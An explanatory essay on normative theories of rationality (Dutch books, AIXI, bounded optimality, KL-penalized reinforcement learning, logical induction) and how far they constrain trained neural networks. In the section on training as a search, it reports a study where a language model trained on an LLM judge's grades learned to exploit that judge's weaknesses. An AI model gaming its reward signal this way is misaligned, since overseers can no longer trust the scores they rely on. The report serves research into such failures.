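# Theories of rationality for limited agents, and whether they constrain trained neural networks

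## Ideal agents, trained networks and what a theory between them must do

Theories of rationality describe how an agent, meaning anything that takes in information and chooses actions, ought to form beliefs and make choices given its aims. The standard theory took shape in statistics, economics and philosophy between the 1920s and the 1950s. It describes an ideal agent, which has unlimited computation, follows probability theory and maximizes expected utility. No person or machine fits that description, and several newer theories attempt to define rationality for agents that fall short of it. Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis take into account the computation needed to make a decision. Logical induction covers an agent's beliefs about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, and infra-Bayesianism covers choice in an environment that none of the agent's hypotheses describes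 exactly. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks that engineers produce by training, with little reference to any of these theories. Whether the theories are still informative about those networks depends largely on what one wants a theory to do.

These theories are primarily *normative*: they concern how an agent ought to believe or choose. A *descriptive* theory concerns how agents actually behave. The difference determines what counts as evidence against a theory. A gambler who keeps placing bets he is bound to lose refutes a descriptive theory that gamblers never do so, but he doesn't refute the norm against such bets.

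### The ideal agent

An ideal agent's degree of belief in a proposition, its credence, is a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers usually interpret this number through betting. An agent with credence 0.75 in A should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Lin (2022) describes an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. This agent will buy a ticket on A for $75 and a ticket on not-A for $30, spending $105. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back $100 and loses $5 whether A is true or false. A set of bets that are each acceptable alone but together guarantee a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

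The axioms of probability require that no credence be negative, that a certainty have credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" equal the sum of the two credences when A and B exclude each other. As in the example, betting prices that break these axioms always allow a Dutch book, and Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 argued from this fact. The converse matters just as much, because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if agents who did so were equally exposed. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose prices satisfy the axioms.

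It is less clear what this shows about belief. The agent can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, following Alan Hájek, also points out that a generous bookmaker could take the opposite side of every bet and guarantee the same agent a gain. So the theorem identifies a flaw in the prices but doesn't imply that anyone will lose money. Some philosophers prefer an argument from accuracy, which doesn't involve gambling. In this argument, a credence's error is its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Replacing 0.75 and 0.30 with the coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, brings the agent closer to the truth whether or not A is true. The total error falls from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if A is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if A is false.

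When evidence E arrives, the ideal agent updates by *conditionalization*. It drops the possibilities that E rules out and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again:

$$\mathrm{Cr}'(X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cr}(X \cap E)}{\mathrm{Cr}(E)}$$

Then it acts on the result by maximizing expected utility, the average value of each option's outcomes weighted by how probable they are. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, has a bread distributor who must order before he knows the weather. His profits in dollars are:

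| | 700 loaves | 800 loaves | 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 21.00 | 19.00 | 17.00 |
| No rain | 21.00 | 24.00 | 26.50 |

Suppose that he cares only about the money and starts with credence 0.5 in rain. The three orders are worth 21.00, 21.50 and 21.75 on average, so he should take 900 loaves. In the evening he sees clouds. If he earlier gave credence 0.4 to clouds followed by rain and 0.1 to clouds followed by a dry day, his credence in rain now rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The averages become 21.00, 20.00 and 18.90, so he should cut the order to 700.

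Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* recounts how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this picture of choice the mainstream one in economics in the 1940s. Leonard Savage gave it a deeper foundation in 1954. His axioms concern only preferences among options, and he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses *as if* maximizing expected utility under some probabilities. The theorem describes a pattern of choices and leaves open what goes on inside the chooser.

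### Three assumptions that no machine meets

The distributor's problem has only four possibilities, so he can do the calculations by hand. In larger problems, the theory depends on assumptions that are hard to see in this small example.

One is *logical omniscience*, knowledge of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the axioms require credence 1 in it, however hard it is to prove. Savage himself noted that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) replied that the difficulty extends to every logical consequence of what a person knows. Someone with no idea whether a theorem is true might sensibly give it credence 0.5, but anyone who has the proof could then make a Dutch book against him. *Logical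 uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity follows from what one knows but which one has not yet computed. Faster hardware does not remove it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, note that by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory.

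*Realizability* is the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time, and starts with credence one half in each. Every head multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5, so a surplus of twelve heads puts the odds near 130 to 1. As the tossing continues, a fair coin keeps producing surpluses of any size in both directions, so the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

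Even when realizability fails, the learner's probability for any sequence of tosses is at least half of what either hypothesis assigns to it. In general, a Bayesian learner that starts with credence $\pi(h)$ in hypothesis $h$ assigns at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$ to evidence $e$, so its total log loss (the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened) exceeds that of $h$ by at most $-\log \pi(h)$. For the coin, this limit is one bit, however many tosses there are. Demski and Garrabrant call this bounded loss, and they list the problems that can still occur without realizability: the oscillation described above, miscalibrated probabilities, bad estimates of averages and of hidden variables, and mistakes about what causes what.

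The remaining assumption is that the agent is *outside the environment*, as the distributor's brain is separate from the weather. If an agent is a physical object in the world it models, a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which the agent cannot hold.

### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, carries the ideal agent as far as it will go and makes all of these assumptions at once. It interacts with an unknown environment in turns. At each turn $k$ it emits an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and it chooses by this rule:

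$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. The last sum covers every program that, when run on a universal computer $U$ and given AIXI's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards so far, followed by some imagined continuation up to the final turn $m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The sum excludes programs that contradict the history, as conditionalization requires. The formula omits the rescaling, which would multiply the value of every action by the same factor and so would not change the choice. The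 square bracket adds up the rewards, and the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each later turn.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. The weights depend on the choice of universal computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau that some choices produce an AIXI that never comes to act optimally, and that extra exploration can fix this.

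Evaluating the formula requires knowing what every program eventually outputs, a strong form of logical omniscience that no computer can achieve. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, so no program can arrive at its choices by revising a provisional answer until the answer settles. An agent that only aims to come within a small margin of the best expected reward can be limit computable. The results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, also assume realizability, which means that the true environment behaves like one of the programs.

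AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and AIXI is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes an environment that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. They also examine a variant that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. The simplest environment they could devise returns each action as the reward. Even there, on some infinite sequence of actions, the variant never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. However, an adversary picks that sequence, and nobody knows whether the variant would ever produce it by its own choices.

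### Trained networks

A trained network comes about quite differently. It is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. In a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Training starts from arbitrary weights. At each step the computer runs the network on samples of text, calculates the loss $L$ (here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next), and moves every weight $w$ a little in the direction that lowers it:

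$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This is gradient descent. Genewein and colleagues describe the current recipe as minimizing log loss in this way and then adding some reinforcement learning, in which similar adjustments raise a reward.

The update does not refer to Dutch books, conditionalization or expected utility. The network's last layer does force the next-token probabilities to sum to 1. But a forecast such as "75 percent chance of rain" is text, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the same network will answer "25 percent" when asked for the chance of a dry day.

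Training connects networks to ideal agents indirectly. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so a network that minimized this loss would be a coherent predictor of text. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard large-scale training as a resource-bounded approximation to the predictor inside AIXI, but they leave open how far reinforcement learning adds anything like AIXI's planning. A coherent predictor of text could still give incoherent forecasts of the weather, because people write many incoherent forecasts and a perfect predictor of their writing would reproduce them.

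This gap appears in practice. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for probabilities of related events drawn from stock returns, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase that incoherence tenfold. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective, which would add the missing rule to the loss explicitly.

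### Designing an agent and predicting one

Incoherent forecasts are no objection to a normative theory, and whether they matter to a researcher who wants to use one depends on the researcher's purpose. Wentworth (2019), in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, observed that people who study agents for the sake of AI safety want two different things. Some want to design an artificial agent with good properties, and they need only one design that has them, however many other agents do not. Others want to describe agents that already exist, and they need a result of the form "any system with these properties must also have that one", where the starting properties are realistic enough for actual systems to have. Wentworth gives the example of logical induction, which he considers a major step for design because it shows that an agent with finite resources can eventually hold sane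 beliefs about logic. He thinks it is mostly unhelpful for description, because bacteria and cats probably do not contain logical inductors.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews the case for and against research on such designs as a route to AI safety. Rice and Manheim use logical quantifiers to draw a similar distinction, which they credit to Demski. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict how the AI system x will act. A theory for building agents succeeds if P(x) is true for at least one x. A theory for predicting agents needs P(x) to be true for all x, including systems that people build by methods they do not understand.

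Taken literally, "for all" asks too much, since the totality of possible systems includes lookup tables with any contents whatever. Wentworth's wording supplies the repair, which is a condition C that the system must meet before the theory has anything to say about its behavior B:

$$\text{design: } \exists x\; S(x) \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \forall x\,\bigl(C(x) \rightarrow B(x)\bigr)$$

S is whatever standard the designer has set. A proof of the left-hand statement supports the right-hand one only if someone also shows that the systems of interest meet C.

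AIXI falls on both sides of this line. It is a single design, but its optimality is also a claim about all agents, since none can beat its average performance. Genewein and colleagues liken the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't include plans for an engine. But thermodynamics limits the efficiency of each particular engine, and an engineer can calculate that limit. AIXI's limit applies to average performance over all computable environments. Nobody can compute that average, and a network may behave in any way in the environment where people use it without coming near the limit.

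A theory can be worth having without predicting anything. Demski and Garrabrant defend studying agents that cannot be run, arguing that the aim is to understand something that also matters for agents that can. They add that the features that make a model intractable sometimes also make it too unlike what it is meant to explain.

### What it takes to constrain a network

To *constrain* a network in the sense that matters for prediction, a theory must rule out some behavior, given facts about the network that people can check. Several of the results above come close to doing this.

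The bound on the coin learner's loss holds after every toss, and a learner that fell two bits behind one of its hypotheses would violate it. But the bound assumes that the learner is a Bayesian mixture with known starting credences, and nobody can read such credences off the weights of a large network. Anyone can test the premise of the converse Dutch book theorem by asking a network for its probabilities and checking them against the axioms, but once they pass, the conclusion that no bettor can exploit those same probabilities adds little. A useful constraint starts from something measurable, such as a network's size, its training loss or its score on a set of tasks, and reaches a conclusion about something else.

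*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves roughly the kind of theorem that could connect ideal agents to trained networks. The theorem assumes that an agent has low regret, meaning that it loses little reward compared with a stated benchmark policy, across a wide range of goals that take many steps to reach. It follows that the agent's choices encode an approximate model of its environment, so no agent can succeed this broadly without one. The original proof covers only fully observed environments and does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that randomize their actions and see only part of their surroundings. The premise can be checked in a small simulated world, where a computer can find the best policy and compare the agent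 with it, but it is much harder to establish in the open world.

Another obstacle is that many theorems about learning offer only an *asymptotic guarantee*, which describes behavior in the limit but sets no deadline. If a theorem guarantees that an agent's predictions converge on the truth, even a billion bad predictions in a row are consistent with it. Networks run for a finite time and their users see finite records, so a theory that constrains networks must exclude behavior that could appear in such a record.

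Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, complained that psychologists often credited a theory for fitting their data closely, although a close fit does not show which data the theory could *not* have fitted. The bread distributor illustrates the complaint. With the profits in the table, ordering 900 loaves is best if his credence in rain is below about 0.56, ordering 800 is best between there and 0.60, and ordering 700 is best above that. An observer who does not know his credence can therefore explain any of the three orders as the maximization of expected utility, and so learns nothing about whether he maximizes it. But if the observer first finds out that the distributor would pay up to 30 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, the theory predicts an order of 900 loaves before he places it, and an order of 700 would count against the theory.

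## Theorems on the best program for a limited machine

The bread distributor lost no money by calculating his best order. If he had hundreds of products and a van waiting outside, the delay could lose him more than the better order would earn, and expected utility theory has no rule for when to stop calculating. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed one called *satisficing*, in which an agent looks at options until one meets a preset standard, the aspiration level, and takes it. Suppose the distributor has seen the clouds and wants an expected profit of at least 20 dollars. He first considers 900 loaves, which would bring 18.90 dollars, and rejects that order. He then considers 800, which would bring 20 dollars, and accepts it without finding out that 700 would have brought 21.

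Satisficing is easy to carry out, but it leaves open where the aspiration level should come from. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described a more demanding ideal, which he called type II rationality: maximizing expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. Each piece of thinking then has a *value of computation*, the improvement it brings to the decision minus its cost. Take an agent that earns 1 for a correct answer. A quick guess, which costs nothing, is right 70 percent of the time, and a check that takes ten steps is right 90 percent of the time. If each step costs $c$, the value of the check is

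$$(0.9 - 10c) - 0.7 = 0.2 - 10c,$$

so the check pays only if a step costs less than 0.02.

### Choosing the program instead of the thought

To do that subtraction, the agent needs to know the two success rates and how much each step reduces its utility. Suppose that estimating them takes four steps. Those steps reduce its utility too, so the agent should first work out whether the estimate is worth making, which takes more steps, and so on. This deliberation regress is why Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), doubted that Good's ideal could serve as a standard for machines. They pictured the ideal as one machine that works on the problem while another, the controller, chooses which computations it does. The ideal ignores the time the controller takes, and the controller's problem is often the harder of the two. In chess, for example, the controller would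 always have to select exactly the positions that reveal the best move before time runs out.

Their alternative was to optimize the program from outside. A machine $M$ can run some set of programs $\mathcal{L}_M$. Put a program $l$ on the machine, place the machine in an environment $E$, and let $V(l, M, E)$ be the utility of everything that then happens. If the designer expects environment $E$ with probability $p(E)$, the *bounded-optimal* program is

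$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(l, M, E).$$

A program can still include steps that determine how long it deliberates. Those steps use the machine's time like any others, so the program's score already reflects the time they take, and no further level of deliberation needs a justification. The score doesn't include the designer's effort.

The ideal agent, by contrast, is the best of all functions from observations to actions, including those that no program on $M$ could compute in time. For example, a chess program that searched the whole game tree would eventually find the best move, but only long after its time had run out. A computer with eight megabytes of memory holds $2^{26}$ bits, so it has at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. Because this number is finite, at least one program has the best expected score against grandmasters under tournament rules, though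 nobody knows which.

A limit on the machine can also change what kind of behavior is best. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game is repeated and the players know the number of rounds, players with no such limit defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later proved: if each player's number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

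### What Russell and Subramanian proved

Their exact results concern a simple machine that has several ready-made decision procedures and runs some of them in order. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward of acting immediately on its output. When each time step reduces the reward by a fixed penalty, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its full running time. In the example above, that program is "always check" if the penalty is less than 0.02 per step and "always guess" if it is more. Neither program spends time choosing between checking and guessing.

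When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of procedures can do better than any one of them alone. Suppose the agent must answer when a bell rings, and the bell is equally likely to ring at any moment in the next twenty steps. Guessing alone earns 0.7. Checking alone earns 0.45, because half the time the bell rings before the check is done. A program that guesses, then starts the check and replaces the guess if the check finishes, earns 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that finds the best sequence from $n$ procedures in time proportional to $n^2$ times their total running time. They tested it on a simulated mail sorter whose procedures were forty neural networks, assuming that accuracy rose with running time. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

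For more complicated machines they expected exact optimality to be out of reach, and they defined a looser standard. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if

$$\exists k, n_0\;\; \forall l',\, n > n_0: \quad V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n),$$

where $V^*$ is the program's worst score in environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In other words, on a machine $k$ times as fast the program would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. Computer scientists use the same kind of slack when they compare sorting algorithms by how their running times grow.

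This slack makes some general constructions possible. Suppose a designer has the best program for each of the deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but doesn't know the real deadline. Running the programs in that order is nearly as good as knowing it. To match a program that answers at time $t$, the sequence must finish the first program whose deadline is at least $t$. That deadline is less than $2t$, and all the programs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ together, so a machine four times as fast finishes them by time $t$. Russell and Subramanian proved that this construction is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a whole family of time pressures at once, provided the program has a way to decide when to stop. A signal announcing the deadline is enough. If utility instead falls at a fixed rate as time passes, the program needs an aspiration level, so the proof supports Simon's stopping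 rule in this case.

The looser standard gives little guidance about existing systems. Its guarantee is asymptotic in the complexity of the environment, so it doesn't apply below $n_0$, and a program can meet the standard even if it needs a machine a million times faster.

### The designer's problem is hard too

The definition leaves out the designer's effort, so how large that effort is remains a separate question. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the instance's size. An *NP-hard* problem has no such algorithm unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

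The ideal agent's problem is intractable even in small cases. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows how a signal is produced but has no table of its probabilities, like an investor who understands how a firm's books, managers and auditor jointly produce a disclosure. Liu proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no tractable method picks the best action after every signal, unless a single action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even with only two possible signals. If a guarantee must hold after every signal, it is also intractable to approximate the best action any better than the agent could without looking at the signal. Sampling works if the agent only has to come close to the best average payoff with high probability, and the number of possible signals is not too large.

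Taking an agent's limits into account can make the designer's problem harder. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) define a search problem whose input is a list of situations, the way the agent perceives them, the value of each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds with the computation each requires. The task is to find a mind whose average performance reaches some threshold without requiring too much computation. They prove that this is NP-hard when the candidates are resource-rational, meaning that they make the best trade between the quality of a decision and the computation needed to reach it. The threshold can be far below the optimum, so settling for "good enough" does not in general make the problem tractable. A classical expected-utility maximizer, by contrast, is easy to design because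 a short program that tries every action is enough, but the agent must then carry out an intractable computation.

Psychologists who explain behavior as optimal have several replies to such results. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that people need only behave *as if* they did the calculation, just as a bird flies without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, answer that intractability is a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs, so it affects an unconscious or neural process as much as a calculation on paper. They add that evolution could not have stored the answers in advance, since people face an unlimited range of new inputs. And if people use a heuristic, it must differ from the intractable function on infinitely many inputs, so they argue that the function the heuristic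 computes is the right description of what people do.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed resource-rational analysis as a method in psychology, hold that evolution has already found good mechanisms for most decisions. Rich and colleagues reply that mutation and selection are a randomized search, and that randomness does not remove the limit. They concede that the world may be "friendly", meaning that most of the problems that arise in it happen to be solvable.

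The most promising of these replies is that the actual environment may be an easy one. Hardness proofs concern the worst case over all environments, whereas a species or a training run faces a particular one, and Russell and Subramanian's algorithm shows that some restricted problems are easy. The proofs therefore rule out a general method for finding the best program, but a given network could still be close to the best. They also mean that we can't infer that a system is nearly bounded-optimal just because an optimizer produced it.

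### A price on leaving the default

Another approach assigns a cost to changing one's behavior and ignores the details of the machine. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the physical fact that squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box takes work proportional to $-\log p$. They then derive the same cost from three conditions: the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, less probable events cost more, and the cost of a change made in stages is the sum of the stages' costs. Probabilities multiply across stages while costs add, and only a logarithm turns products into sums, so the cost must be $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$ for some constant $\beta$.

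Now let an agent have default choice probabilities $p_0(x)$ and utilities $U(x)$. It picks new probabilities $q(x)$ to maximize expected utility minus the cost of the change:

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p_0$, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define

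$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

Solving this for $U(x)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(q) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*),$$

which is largest when $q = p^*$. The best choice probability is therefore proportional to the default probability times $e^{\beta U}$.

Suppose that the distributor habitually orders 700, 800 or 900 loaves with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and that, given the clouds, those orders are worth \$21.00, \$20.00 and \$18.90. With $\beta = 0$ he keeps these habitual probabilities. With $\beta = 1$ per dollar they become about 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33, and with $\beta = 5$ he orders 700 loaves almost 99 percent of the time. As $\beta$ grows without limit, his choices approach the ideal agent's.

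The cost here measures distance from habit, not computing time, so an hour of thought that ends in the habitual choice probabilities has zero cost. The formula also has the kind of problem that Roberts and Pashler complained about, because an observer can fit any set of nonzero choice probabilities perfectly by setting $U(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}$. The formula can rule out a set of choice probabilities only if the observer has measured the default, the utilities and $\beta$ independently.

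### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

For some language models, all three are known, because engineers wrote them down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score responses, and training adjusts the language model to raise the score. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, this stage typically includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it stood before the stage began, because a model that pursued the learned reward alone could exploit its errors. For a prompt $x$, the objective is to maximize

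$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\bigr).$$

This is Ortega and Braun's objective with the reference model as the default, the reward as the utility and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so its optimum has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the result is the same if the reward comes from an automatic correctness check.

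The formula implies that two responses with equal rewards keep their original relative odds, which people can test. If the reference model gives one correct wording three times the probability of another, so does the optimum, and a trained model that uses only the first wording has not reached it. The optimum's accuracy also depends heavily on the reference model's. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The optimum is then right 96 percent of the time if the reference model is right once in a thousand tries, but only about once in 45,000 tries if the reference model is right once in a billion.

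These are properties of the optimum, and training only moves toward it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that nobody computes the exact maximizer for a large language model, since that would mean listing every possible response. Instead, the training program repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the weights.

Many current recipes have also dropped the penalty, especially those that train models to reason on problems with checkable answers. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the better ones more probable. The main runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) use no reference penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its objective but sets the coefficient to 0.0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the model and its reference did not both fit in the memory of two processors. *Frontier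 Learning* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero except in its longest runs, where a value of 0.0001 helps keep the model's outputs varied.

Other recipes keep a penalty but measure drift from different references. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on AI-assisted peer review, uses the textbook version, with a frozen reference and a coefficient of 0.1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) measures drift from a moving average of the model's own recent weights, so the default moves during training. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes drift from the version of the model that produced the latest samples, and it collapsed without that penalty when rewards were sparse. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained separate specialists for its V4 models with GRPO and then merged them by distillation, which the formula doesn't cover.

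So the formula describes the target of only some training stages. Without a penalty, all responses that tie for the highest reward maximize the objective equally well, and which of them the model produces depends on the course of training. Where the penalty remains, it protects against flawed rewards or stabilizes training. It doesn't measure how much computation the model uses, and a network does the same amount of arithmetic per token whatever the penalty's coefficient is.

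### Training as a search for the best program

A more direct argument connects bounded optimality to trained networks. A network's architecture is a machine, its weights are a program, and training searches for the weights with the best score. If the search works well, the trained network should be close to bounded-optimal.

The argument depends on what counts as the machine. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild recounts a dispute over this question. Jennifer Carr objects that under theories of bounded rationality, some limitations count as excuses, such as a small memory, and others do not, such as a habit of bad reasoning, with no principled line between them. David Thorstad answers that the limitations that count are those of the agent's cognitive architecture, the capacities that stay fixed over time. For a network, that suggests counting the arrangement of layers as the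 machine and the weights as the program. But the weights of a deployed network usually stay fixed too, and if they count as part of the machine, it has only one program to run, which is trivially the best. Lopez-Wild prefers to assume only that the agent is computable, and proves that on a broad class of spaces no computable probability measure is merely finitely additive. This result applies to every machine, but a violation would involve infinitely many propositions at once, so it could not appear in a finite record.

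If a network's weights are the program, the claim that the program is optimal is substantive and easy to refute in particular cases. Whenever further training raises the network's score without changing its architecture, the earlier weights were not optimal.

One reason to expect a gap between the best program and the one training finds is that gradient descent searches locally. It takes small steps from wherever it starts and never compares all possible programs. *Neural Thickets* (2026) supports the view that training after the initial stage mostly selects or sharpens skills already latent in the network, and finds many specialists for different tasks close to the pretrained weights. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) examines a related limit. A learner that always generates responses from the beginning sees only the partial responses that its base model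 reaches by itself. The paper proves that giving the learner a different kind of access to the model can change how hard the task is, even when the reward, the penalized objective and the set of allowed policies stay the same.

Training also scores programs only by its own objective. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, using grades from another language model, the judge, as the reward. The trained models could earn high rewards, but evaluation by a stronger judge showed that they were exploiting the first judge's weaknesses. Adding a drift penalty, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, did not stop this. The score also leaves out computing time unless engineers add a penalty for it, as they do when they train models to use less reasoning.

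Russell and Subramanian proved that if a learning algorithm finds procedures within $\epsilon$ of the best in their class and estimates their quality to within $\epsilon_q$, then with high probability the program assembled from them falls short of the bounded optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The theorem assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, though they noted that an agent's own learning may change that distribution. When the assumption holds, $\epsilon_q$ is easy to control, because 10,000 fresh test cases are enough to estimate a success rate to within two percentage points with a probability above 99.9 percent. But $\epsilon$ is the distance to the best procedure the machine could run, and nobody knows how good that procedure is for a large network.

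## Logical induction, a theory of belief with limited computation

The theorems on bounded optimality concern the reward a program receives, not the beliefs it holds while it runs. But a program that runs out of time before finishing a calculation still needs an estimate of the answer. Its uncertainty about that answer is logical uncertainty, which further computation can reduce without any new observation.

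The probability axioms rule out such uncertainty for an ideal agent because they require logical omniscience. Hacking and others proposed waiving this requirement for each logical consequence until the agent has proved it. Their proposal doesn't specify what credence the agent should have in the consequence before then.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They collected from earlier work seventeen properties that a good reasoner about mathematics might have, but some of these conflict. For example, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true general claim about numbers as it sees more instances. So they built the theory on a single property, that nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice,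 and derived ten of the others from it.

### A market in mathematical claims

The theory divides time into days. A *deductive process* outputs proven sentences, and $D_n$ is the finite set it has output by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

The reasoner's beliefs are prices. On day $n$ it assigns each sentence φ a price $P_n(\varphi)$, between $0 and $1, for a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. It must buy or sell shares at that price.

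A *trader* is a program that takes the day number $n$ and outputs a strategy for buying and selling. The strategy can depend on every price so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make it jump from buying to selling. An efficient trader produces its strategy in time at most polynomial in $n$. One very simple trader buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other, and it can profit whatever φ is about. Tests for arbitrage in language models' forecasts exploit the same kind of mismatch.

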